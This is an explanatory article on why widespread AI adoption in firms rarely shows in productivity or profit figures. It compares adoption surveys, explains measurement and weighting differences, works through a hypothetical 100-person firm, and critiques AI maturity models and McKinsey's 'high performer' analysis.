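# AI adoption surveys and measured productivity: why widespread use of AI in firms rarely shows in their results

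## What is being compared when AI adoption is set against productivity?

AI adoption is a firm's use of artificial intelligence, and its exact definition depends on the survey. Productivity is the amount a firm or country produces from the labour and other resources it uses. Economists, central banks and consultancies have been trying to measure how AI adoption affects productivity since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but their results are hard to reconcile. In surveys published in 2026, most firms use AI, but few executives report that it has changed profit or output per worker.

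Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about both AI use and productivity. They counted a firm as using AI if it used anything on a list that ranged from text generation and image creation to robotics and autonomous vehicles. By that definition, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. Even if every firm reporting an effect used AI, those firms would make up only about one in six AI users. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for profit in *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, where only a minority of respondents credited AI with any of their organisation's earnings.

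The two percentages are compatible. The 69% is the share of firms in which anyone uses AI for anything, so a firm with one chatbot user counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt its whole operation. The 89% concerns a ratio that depends on everything a firm sells and everyone it employs. Several steps lie between using AI and changing that ratio, and researchers measure different things along the way.

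### Five measures that can move separately

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or, in some statistics, per worker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) divides real output, which is output adjusted for price changes, by hours worked. This ratio can rise because workers have better technology or better managers, or because each worker has more equipment.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to take out the last of these. It is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. The usual starting point, which Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, apply to AI, is the equation

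Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about 0.3 for a whole economy. Dividing by L and taking growth rates gives

growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

If a firm gives each worker 10% more capital, labour productivity rises by about 3% with no change in total factor productivity (TFP). Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as the labour productivity growth that remains after subtracting the part capital explains. This matters for AI because most firms rent it. A company that buys its own servers adds to its capital stock, whereas one that subscribes records an operating expense, and any resulting gain in sales per worker is counted as TFP growth.

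Surveys of firms usually measure revenue per employee, a rough stand-in for labour productivity, because executives know their revenue and headcount. A firm can lift this figure by raising its prices, without producing anything more. It can also lift it by closing its call centre and paying a contractor to answer the phones, which reduces headcount while sales stay the same and nobody becomes more efficient. Value added, which is revenue minus the goods and services a firm buys in, accounts for the contractor's fee but requires data that short questionnaires rarely collect. Yotzov and colleagues define their measure as the *volume* of sales per employee, which in principle removes the effect of price changes, but respondents may not make that adjustment when they answer.

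EBIT, earnings before interest and taxes, is what remains of revenue after operating costs such as wages, materials and the wear on equipment. It rises when energy gets cheaper or a firm holds down pay, though neither makes anyone more productive. Productivity can also rise without raising EBIT much. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026), the economist Chad Syverson points out that productivity growth lowers costs, which in turn lowers prices. Where competitors all have the same tools, most of the gain may therefore go to customers rather than shareholders.

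Time saved differs from the other four measures because it measures neither output nor money. In the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimate it by asking people who used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) how many additional hours they would have needed last week to complete the same work without it. The answer is a hypothetical estimate, and it doesn't show what the person did with the saved hours, so time saved can be large while the other four measures don't change.

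### From the task to the economy

Most of the optimism about AI and productivity comes from experiments on single tasks. Researchers give an AI tool to some participants but not others, then compare how fast and how well each group does the task. In one experiment, summarised in Hazan's *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (2026), ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed for a writing task by 40% and raised the quality of the result by 18%. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports similar gains across the literature, roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, where people do their real jobs.

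Those ranges depend on the conditions of the experiments. More than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed concern simple tasks, with a clear goal and little need for background knowledge or coordination with other people. Experimenters also often tell participants to use the tool and train them in it, as aleximas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research. An ordinary employee may get neither instructions nor training. AI can also lower performance. In an experiment with 758 consultants that both aleximas and Hazan describe, those using GPT-4 did markedly worse than their colleagues on a task chosen to lie beyond the model's abilities. But the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues dates from September 2025 and covers models much weaker than the ones firms now use, so 60% is not necessarily a ceiling.

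A worker's week contains many tasks, and AI helps with only some of them. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports time savings for 156 work activities. The largest were around 10–12%, for problem-solving with data analysis and for writing educational materials, and the average was 1.9%. Experiments have found larger savings, but much of the difference is arithmetic, since a tool that cuts 40% from a task occupying a tenth of the week saves 4% of the week.

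In the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers used it for 6.3% of all working hours and saved the equivalent of 2.2% of hours. This means 6.3 assisted hours did the work of about 8.5 unassisted ones, a gain of roughly a third, which is within the range found in experiments. So by workers' own estimates, the task-level gain also appears outside experiments, but it applies to only about one working hour in sixteen.

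Evidence about a firm comes from its sales, headcount, costs and profit, which depend on things no single worker controls, such as whether colleagues can absorb the faster work and whether customers want more of it. Evidence about the economy comes from national output per hour, which also reflects firms that have never used AI, firms opening and closing, and workers moving between firms. Projections often skip the firm level. They commonly multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by an assumed or measured saving per task. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) objects to this method because researchers have rarely estimated the parameters that matter, such as how quickly gains taper off from one task or firm to the next.

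An adoption rate therefore records only whether firms use AI, while a productivity figure is a ratio of output to input measured several levels above individual tasks. The evidence has to show what happens to the double-digit gains between the tasks and the productivity figure.

### A firm of 100 people

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Forty of them use AI, and each user saves 5% of working time, or two hours. The firm saves 80 hours out of 4,000, which is 2%. These numbers are invented but close to what American workers report.

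The firm's accounts, also invented, show revenue of $20 million a year, or $200,000 per employee. Payroll costs $8 million, materials and other inputs that rise with output cost $6 million, and fixed costs are $4 million, which leaves EBIT of $2 million. The 2% can affect these accounts in several ways.

| What happens to the 80 hours a week | Output per hour | Revenue per employee | EBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
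| Staff produce more, and the firm sells it at the old price | +2% | +2% | +14% |
| Staff produce more, and the firm cuts prices by 2% to sell it | +2% | about 0 | −6% |
| Staff work at an easier pace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff work at an easier pace, and the firm pays for the AI | 0 | 0 | −2% |
| Checking takes 40% of the hours; the firm sells the extra output from the rest at the old price and pays for the AI | +1.2% | +1.2% | +7% |

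The top row is the case people usually have in mind. Sales grow by $400,000 while payroll and fixed costs stay the same, and the only added cost is $120,000 of materials, so a small saving in hours produces a large rise in profit. This requires customers who will buy 2% more at the same price, and users whose work was limiting output. If the firm has to cut prices to find those customers, output per hour rises by the same amount but profit falls. An executive at that firm could truthfully report higher productivity, flat revenue per employee and lower earnings from the same 80 hours.

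The simplest outcome is slack, where people finish sooner and take longer over lunch or the next job. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that workers whose employers don't know about the saved time may take it as leisure on the job, which makes them better off but leaves measured productivity unchanged. If they went home early instead, and the firm recorded the shorter hours, output *per hour* would rise by 2% while output *per employee* stayed the same. The firm could also try to employ two fewer people, but the 80 saved hours are spread over 40 jobs, two hours in each, so no whole job has disappeared.

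Baslandze and colleagues found that the median US firm with fewer than 500 staff expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, which for this firm is $35,700 a year. The saved time is worth $160,000 at the firm's wages, so fees at typical prices do not cancel the gain by themselves. However, if the saved time produces no extra output that year, the fees leave the firm slightly worse off.

Checking AI output takes away more of the gain. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday in which reviewing, correcting and verifying AI output took up 37–40% of the time that AI appeared to save. At 40%, 48 of the 80 hours remain, worth $96,000 in wages. A firm that spent $2,400 a year on tools for each of its 40 users would spend as much as those hours are worth. That budget is well above the median but plausible for heavy users, and Tinkoff and colleagues report that operating costs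 already limit AI use at some organisations. The deduction for checking is right only if the 5% is the saving before checking time is subtracted. But answers to the question that Bick, Blandin and Deming ask should already allow for checking, because someone who spent an hour repairing a draft has an hour less to report.

In each row of the table, workers would report the same gross saving of 2% of hours. The largest productivity gain is also 2%, and the revenue of a firm this size can easily rise or fall by that much for reasons unrelated to AI.

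The 2% is also a one-time increase in the *level* of output, so AI will keep adding to productivity growth only if the time saved keeps growing. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the data series behind the American figures, rises from 1.4% of hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If every saved hour had become output, this increase would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

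### An old puzzle and four explanations

Economists saw a similar mismatch with computers. In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Baslandze and colleagues). *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that US productivity growth had dropped from 2.9% a year before 1973 to 1.1% by 1987. Syverson's figures show that it recovered to nearly 3% only in the decade after 1995.

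There are four competing explanations for why widespread AI use rarely shows in firms' results, and the hundred-person firm can illustrate each one. One is shallow use: too few people use AI, for too little of their work, so the 2% was small to begin with. If that is the main reason, firms whose staff use AI heavily should already be showing results. Another is that the firm loses the saved time to slack, checking, or work waiting for the next person. Heavy use would then save many hours without increasing output.

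The third explanation is delay. Firms may have to retrain people and reorganise work before AI makes them more productive, so measured productivity stalls and later climbs. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. If it is right, early adopters should pull ahead of other firms over time. The last explanation is mismeasurement. In this view, the gains already exist, as better service or as new ways of working that accountants do not record as assets, but revenue per employee and official output figures don't capture them. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same firm.

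## How many firms use AI, and why do surveys disagree?

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Yotzov and colleagues found an even wider gap among recent studies, whose estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. Some of the spread comes from timing, since adoption is rising fast. The rest comes from what survey designers ask, whom they ask and how they add up the answers.

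Six surveys cover the range of estimates. Tinkoff and colleagues run McKinsey's yearly survey, and Yotzov and colleagues work with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia to survey executives. Governments run the other four. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports on AI questions in the fortnightly business survey run by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). British officials commissioned a telephone survey for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey, and the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, publishes the results.

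The US Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey of businesses every two weeks. The Bureau's summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), gives an AI use rate of 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, charts the Bureau's data up to October.

| Survey | Rate | Dates | Respondents | What counts as use | Weighting |
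|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, by Tinkoff and colleagues | 89% | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries, online | "Regular use" in at least one business function | Each country's share of world GDP |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | Any technology on a list | Employment |
| ONS | 35% | June 2026 | 38,637 UK businesses; the rate covers those with 10 or more employees | Any technology on a list | Business population |
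| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | 32%, up from 16% in 2025 | Jan–April 2026 | 3,503 UK businesses, by telephone | Any use of AI by the business | Representative sample of businesses |
| Eurostat, from data.europa.eu | 20% | Early 2025 | 157,000 firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight listed technologies | Each firm counts once |
| US Census Bureau, as charted by Kent Applied | 24.6% | Sept–Oct 2026 | Employers of every size | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Each firm counts once |

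Eurostat's figure of 20% is already out of date. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) puts AI adoption among German firms at 37%, up from 26% a year earlier. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise from 38% to 55% in Finland. Growth this fast can distort comparisons between surveys a year apart, but it cannot explain why surveys from the same few months disagree. Executives surveyed around the turn of 2026, for example, put German adoption at 65%, compared with Destatis' 37%.

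### What counts as use

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could honestly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 7% under the old wording and 17% under the new.

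*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026), a review of 44 firm-level studies, attributes the gap between those two figures to wording. Some of the gap is growth, however, because the 7% dates from the first quarter of 2025 and the 17% from November. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that the rate under the old wording rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level of about 9.6% that month. Growth therefore accounts for at least 2.5 of the ten points, and the new wording for roughly seven.

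The new wording made the most difference in industries where AI is furthest from the product. Allen found that it raised the reported rate by 159% in manufacturing, compared with 47% in professional services such as law and consulting, where firms sell writing and analysis.

Eurostat's survey allows a cleaner test because the same firms report both whether they use AI and what they use it for. In 2025, 20% of firms used AI for some purpose and 4% used it for production.

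Listing specific technologies also raises the count. Eurostat shows managers eight, including text mining, speech recognition and image recognition, and counts a firm as using AI if it ticks any of them. The Census Bureau asks a single general question with a few examples. A company whose accounting software reads scanned invoices may not think of this as AI until it sees "image recognition" on a list. Bick and colleagues used the European ratio to estimate that 34% of US firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025, twice what the Census Bureau measured that November with its broader wording. Similar gaps remained when they left out firms with fewer than 10 employees.

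Results also depend on which technologies a survey counts as AI and what it counts as use. In the American part of the executive survey, 78% of employees worked at firms using some kind of AI, but only 54% worked at firms using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. McKinsey has changed its definition three times since 2017. It first counted organisations using AI in a core part of the business or at scale, and since 2025 it has counted those with regular use in at least one function, so its long upward trend combines answers to different questions.

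Payment records can also measure AI use, without a questionnaire. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Payment records miss firms that use only free tools, and the ONS found that free tools were the most common route to AI in British manufacturing, retail and hospitality. The payments figure is still about twice the Census Bureau's for the same month, although missing those firms should make it lower. The most likely reason is that the businesses in the payments data differ from American businesses in general.

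### Counting firms and counting employees

Suppose ten firms employ 800 people between them. An insurer has 600 employees, of whom 150 use AI, and a manufacturer has 120, of whom 30 do. The other eight firms have ten employees each. Only one of these, a design studio, has adopted AI, and eight of its employees use it. Four of the 70 employees at the remaining seven firms use chatbots without telling anyone.

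| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Employees whose firm uses AI | 730 of 800 | 91% |
| Employees who use AI themselves | 192 of 800 | 24% |
| Firms where most staff use AI | 1 of 10 | 10% |

All four rates are correct. The 91% is an employment-weighted adoption rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff, so the insurer alone contributes 75 points. That includes its other 450 employees, who never use the technology. According to Bick and colleagues, the executive survey also uses employment weights, so its 69% is closer to the share of employees who work at firms using AI than to the share of firms using it.

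Real economies are about as lopsided as the example. In the US, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, according to Allen. Those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms also adopt AI more often. Across OECD countries, 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI in 2025, and the overall rate was 20.2%, close to the rate for small firms (OECD, 2026). The gap is wider in Latvia, where the statistics office's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, 2026) reports rates of 62.9% for large firms, 15.3% for small ones and 18.5% overall.

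At the end of 2025 the AI adoption rate was 18% in the Census Bureau's survey and 78% in the survey of American executives. Allen thinks the biggest cause of that gap is probably the difference in samples and units of counting, but the effect of weighting suggests a smaller role. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special set of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey that winter. Weighting the answers by employment raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%. Removing the weights from the executive survey lowers its American figure from 78% to 69%. Weighting therefore accounts for between 9 and 14 points of the 60-point gap.

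The executive sample also draws much more heavily on large firms. Companies with 250 or more employees supply 27% of its American answers, compared with 2% of the Census Bureau's. But *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the Census rate for companies of that size was still only 40.7% by autumn 2026. Even a Census sample made up entirely of such companies would fall far short of 78%, so most of the gap must come from the questions and the people answering them.

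### Who answers

Most respondents to the executive survey are chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that these people know best what their firm does with AI, whereas the Census Bureau does not specify who should fill in its form. But respondents' lack of knowledge can explain only part of the gap between the surveys. Allen reports that about 10–11% of Census respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. Even if all of them worked at firms that used AI, the rate would have been about 29%. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the German figures either, because Eurostat's questionnaire is meant for the firm's IT manager, who should know whether it uses AI.

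Executives may instead be too quick to say that their firms use AI. The executive survey first asks respondents about their own use of AI, and Bick and colleagues suspect that this leads some to confuse their own use with their firm's. More than two-thirds of the executives use AI themselves in a typical week. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to present their company as a user of AI. No one has yet measured either effect. Bick and colleagues suggest running the survey without the personal question, which would measure the first.

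McKinsey's 89% is a share of respondents, most of them managers, rather than a share of firms. McKinsey weights their answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. This corrects for countries where few people responded but not for company size, and 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The weighting barely changes the result, since without it 88% of respondents (1,521 of 1,719) said their organisation regularly used AI.

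At least 1,490 of the respondents, or 87%, use AI in their own jobs. That is about twice the share of American workers (43%) who told Bick and colleagues in early 2026 that they did. People who use AI are probably more willing to complete a questionnaire about it. The 89% is therefore a fair estimate for large organisations with an interest in AI, but not for firms in general.

Surveys of workers that use paid online panels raise a similar worry, because anyone who signs up for such a panel is at ease with computers and may be quicker to try AI. Bick and colleagues used Bilendi, a company that recruits people online and charged them $1.74 to $3.89 for each completed survey. They weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. As reassurance, they point out that ChatGPT use in the long-running American version of their survey closely matches the result of a survey that chose homes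 at random from postal addresses. In Britain, their panel produced a lower figure than ONS's own survey of individuals. The panel found 36% of workers using generative AI for their job in early 2026, while ONS found 55% a few months later, though ONS also counted use for education.

### Pilots and unofficial use

Nearly all these surveys count a firm as an AI user even if it has only one trial under way. In McKinsey's survey, 89% of organisations use AI, and 44% of those say they are scaling it. Leaving out those still experimenting or piloting would cut the adoption rate to about 39%. The European Commission's Eurobarometer poll found that 42% of small and medium-sized companies use AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns or supervises work). Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* describes that use as "limited and experimental".

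Unofficial use, by contrast, makes surveys undercount AI use, because a manager who doesn't know that staff use chatbots will answer no. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some firms had staff using AI without having formally adopted it, and others had adopted it, perhaps inside software, without any worker using it for a task. A survey that counted either kind of use would therefore find more than 23%.

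### Most adopters use only a little AI

Official surveys have only recently begun to ask how much firms use AI. ONS notes that its headline rate treats all reported uses alike, from light use to AI embedded in production. In June 2026 it asked British adopters how extensively they used AI, and 10% said extensively. Since 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees had adopted it, extensive users made up about 3.5% of all such businesses. Among adopters with 250 or more staff, 9% reported extensive use, compared with 17% of those with fewer than ten, though the large companies were much more often unsure.

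In Britain, the share of businesses using AI has grown much faster than the extent of use within each business. Between late 2023 and mid-2026, the share nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%, while the average number of AI technologies per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. The number of technologies is a crude measure, as the ONS acknowledges, since an insurer that handled every claim with one language model would score lower than a shop that had tried two image generators. But the share of staff using AI also barely changed. In surveys by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 30% of employees in the average adopting firm used AI in 2025 and 31% in 2026, while the number of adopters doubled.

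Firms that have just adopted AI probably start with a few users and pull the average down. Since the average stayed flat, earlier adopters may well have extended their use. Even so, multiplying the two figures gives about 5% of staff in the average British firm in 2025 and 10% in 2026, counting non-adopters as zero.

American firms also use AI for only a few purposes. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, and that 65% of firms limited it to three or fewer kinds of worker task. Allen reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

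European workers use AI less than Americans do. Bick and colleagues estimate that Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI in early 2026. The share was roughly half as large in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands, and less than a third as large in Germany, France and Italy. The gaps in time spent are wider than the gaps in adoption because Europeans who use AI also spend less time on it.

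### How much could shallow use explain?

The St. Louis Fed estimates that AI saves American workers 2.2% of all hours, or about 5.6% of working time for each of the 39.2% who use it. In the average British firm that has adopted AI, 31% of staff use it. If each of them saved 5.6% of their time, the firm would save roughly 1.7% of its hours. Actual British savings are probably smaller, since Bick and colleagues found lower time savings in every European country they surveyed than in the United States.

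Even if every saved hour became extra sales, revenue per employee would rise by less than 2%, which is easily lost among ordinary movements in revenue. Executives were also asked about the previous three years, and few firms had used AI for that long. About two-thirds of British firms that now use AI have started since late 2023. An executive at a typical adopter could therefore honestly report no effect.

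Shallow use alone is therefore enough to explain weak results at the average adopter, but it explains much less at firms that use AI heavily. If nine in ten employees use AI and save 5.6% of their time, the firm saves 5% of its hours, and a gain of that size should be visible if it reaches output.

The calculation has two limitations. It counts staff who use AI, so it misses AI that runs without them, such as software that sets prices or answers customers on its own, and a company with few users may still depend heavily on AI. Shallow use may also be both a cause of weak results and a consequence of disappointing trials, since a firm that tried AI and gained nothing has little reason to extend it.

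## Do firms at a higher stage of AI maturity perform better?

If shallow use explains why adoption rarely shows in firms' results, firms that use AI deeply should already be doing better than the rest. Yes-or-no questions about adoption can't be used to distinguish deep users from shallow ones, so consultancies, software companies and business schools have built maturity models. A maturity model is a questionnaire with a scoring rule that places each firm at a stage of AI maturity, which is how far the firm has moved from trying AI out to using it widely.

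In most of these models, firms at higher stages report better results. But several models use results to decide a firm's stage. The one large study that measures depth of adoption and revenue from separate records finds no gain in revenue per employee.

### From a questionnaire to a stage

*Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (Kotu, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way of measuring AI maturity. ServiceNow, which sells AI software to large organisations, and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed directors and top executives at 4,473 organisations. The survey covered five dimensions of maturity, namely strategy and leadership, workflow integration, talent, governance, and "realizing value in AI investment". For each dimension, the analysts combined the answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most from firm to firm.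 They put each dimension on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the five. They called a leading group, 18.2% of the sample, Pacesetters.

This method spreads firms out well along a scale, but it uses no information about which practices make money. The scale can also shift from year to year. *New research* (Struble, 2026) reports that the average score on ServiceNow's index fell from 44 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, then rose to 51 in 2026. Over the same period, ServiceNow's definition of maturity changed from running pilots to carrying out a strategy, and the 2026 index has seven dimensions instead of five. Between 2025 and 2026, while the average rose by 16 points, the share of firms that had integrated AI across functions fell from 30% to 16%.

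In McKinsey's simpler approach, Tinkoff and colleagues report whether each respondent's organisation is experimenting with AI, piloting it or scaling it. Among organisations that used AI, the share experimenting fell from 32% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while the share piloting rose from 30% to 34% and the share scaling rose from 38% to 44%. For many organisations, scaling probably means giving everyone a chatbot. Some 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots, but only about 20% said it was scaling AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own.

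A firm's stage depends a good deal on which maturity model it uses. *Ambition Is Everywhere, Maturity Is Rare* (2026), from the market research company IDC, scores 1,900 organisations on strategy, governance, people and technology. It places 61.3% in the lowest two of five stages and 3.1% in the top one. The MIT Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), by contrast, put 64% of firms in the upper two of its four stages in 2025.

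A firm's AI maturity rating also depends on who is judging. IDC asked organisations to describe their own approach to AI and classed some as "thrivers" based on their answers, but only about one in six of these reached its top two stages of maturity.

### Stages that already contain the result

*Building Enterprise AI Maturity* (Weill, Woerner and Sebastian, 2024) sets out the CISR model. In stage 1 firms train staff and write policies on acceptable use. In stage 2 they run pilots, and in stage 3 they build shared platforms and change how people work. Stage 4 firms use AI in all their decisions, and many sell services based on it. *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, 2025) describes Guardian, an American life insurer moving from stage 2 to stage 3. One of its pilots cut the time to quote for a company's employee benefits from 5–7 days to 24 hours, and Guardian planned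 to extend the pilot in 2026.

The researchers set a firm's stage from ratings of AI's effectiveness, not from these activities. They averaged three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100%, of how effective AI was at improving operations, improving customers' experience and supporting the firm's network of partners. Firms below 50% are in stage 1, those from 50% to 74% in stage 2, those from 75% to 99% in stage 3, and those at 100% in stage 4. How well AI works is itself a result, and a manager whose company is having a good year may well rate its AI more generously. Comparing profit across the stages therefore partly compares firms that are pleased with AI with firms that are not.

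| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms, 2022 (721 firms) | 28% | 34% | 31% | 7% |
| Share of firms, 2025 (152 firms) | 13% | 23% | 46% | 18% |
| Profit against industry average, 2022 survey | −9.6 points | −2.2 | +8.7 | +10.4 |
| Profit against industry average, 2025 survey | −15.1 points | −1.4 | +0.8 | +9.9 |

Woerner concludes that firms gain most financially when they move from stage 2 to stage 3, from pilots to scaling. The 2022 figures support this, since profit rises by 10.9 points at that step, more than at any other. In the 2025 figures, profit rises by only 2.2 points at that step, the smallest increase of the three. Profit and growth both rise most between stages 1 and 2, with profit up 13.7 points. Only about 20 firms were in stage 1 and 27 in stage 4, so a handful of unusual companies could produce either pattern. The 2022 survey also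 took place in October, just before ChatGPT appeared, so it mostly describes older, analytical kinds of AI.

Measuring profit against an industry average also means that firms cannot all be above that average. As the share of firms in the upper two stages rose from 38% to 64%, the profit advantage of stage 3 almost disappeared. This would happen if AI gave firms an advantage only while their competitors lagged behind, but also if stage had never affected profit and the average firm had become more positive about AI.

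ServiceNow's index has the same flaw. "Realizing value" made up a fifth of the 2025 score, so firms scored higher if they reported good returns. Kotu and colleagues found that 83% of Pacesetters reported a higher gross margin because of AI, compared with 64% of other firms. They estimated that if the world's 2,000 largest listed companies all became Pacesetters, their combined gross margins would rise by $113 billion. This estimate assumes that the whole association between maturity and margins is causal. ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026* (2026) goes further by including a return of more than 200% in its description of the top stage.

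### McKinsey's high performers

Tinkoff and colleagues treat phase and results separately. They define AI high performers as respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT to AI and describe its value as "significant". In 2026, 92 of the 1,521 respondents whose organisations used AI met this definition. This was about 6%, the same share as in 2025, even though more organisations had reached the scaling phase. The share reporting any contribution to EBIT was also unchanged, at 37%.

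The survey could easily miss a benefit from scaling AI, so the flat shares don't prove that scaling doesn't pay. Suppose half of the organisations that are scaling AI gained some EBIT from it, compared with 27% of the rest. Those invented rates would produce roughly the observed 37% of all organisations. An extra six points of organisations in the scaling phase would then raise that share by only 1.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a survey of this size.

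Nearly three-quarters of high performers say their organisation has fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. High performers are also twice as likely to report that senior leaders are committed to AI, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on it. Tinkoff and colleagues present these habits as a lesson for the majority. Estrada's *Fortune* article, *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work* (2026), draws on them to suggest that finance chiefs should perhaps spend as much of their next AI budget on workflows as on technology.

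This comparison starts from success and looks backwards, but a finance chief needs to know how often the recommended redesign leads to success. The same figures allow a rough estimate. Three-quarters of the 92 high performers is about 70 respondents, and a quarter of the other 1,429 is about 360. So of the roughly 430 respondents whose organisations redesigned workflows, only about one in six was a high performer, though that is still much better than the 2% among those whose organisations did not.

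Redesign may not explain even the difference between one in six and 2%, because the same person reports both the redesign and the profit. Suppose 1,000 people answer the survey and 100 of them are enthusiasts, who tend to describe everything about their firm's AI favorably. Within each group below, redesign has no effect on profit.

| | Respondents | Report redesigned workflows | Report a large profit from AI | Report both |
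|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 180 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 59 | 42 |

High performers would make up 5.9% of this sample. Of these 59 people, 42 (71%) report redesigned workflows, compared with 23% of everyone else. This almost exactly matches McKinsey's pattern, and it comes entirely from mixing two kinds of respondent. The 100 could just as well be unusually well-run firms, which reorganise their work sensibly and also profit from most of what they buy. Nobody knows whether real respondents divide like this, but the published percentages are consistent with it.

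The 5% threshold is also a poor guide to productivity. In the hundred-person firm described earlier, selling 2% more output at the old price added $280,000 to EBIT, or 12% of the new total. Its executives could truthfully place it among the high performers even though its productivity rose only 2%. A firm whose profits had collapsed would qualify even more easily, because 5% of its EBIT would be a smaller amount.

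With 92 people in the group, the estimate of three-quarters would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if McKinsey had drawn them at random. The survey covers 13 industries, an average of seven people from the group in each, so the results provide little evidence about which practices suit a particular industry, such as banking or manufacturing.

### Why the practices could still matter

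There are good reasons to think the advice is partly right. A firm that gives its staff faster tools but keeps every approval and handover the same may only get work to the next queue sooner. Surveys with different sponsors also report similar practices. Struble found that 57% of Pacesetters had a vision for AI that went beyond efficiency, compared with 21% of other firms, and that 36% used agents to run workflows of several steps, compared with 2%. From interviews with executives, Woerner identified redesigning work as one of four challenges in moving from pilots to scaling. In 2002, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt similarly found that firms gained more from computers when they also changed how they organised work.

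The 2002 study provides the strongest of these reasons, because it used firm-level data and concerned a technology whose results were already visible. The agreement between AI surveys is weaker evidence. If enthusiastic respondents overstate both their firms' practices and their profits, they will do so in every survey with this design, and the surveys will agree even though they are wrong.

The surveys also disagree about which practices matter most. Kotu and colleagues divided their $113 billion among the dimensions of maturity, attributing 36% to leadership, 30% to governance and 23% to spending. The other 11% covers everything else, including workflow integration, where McKinsey's high performers stand out.

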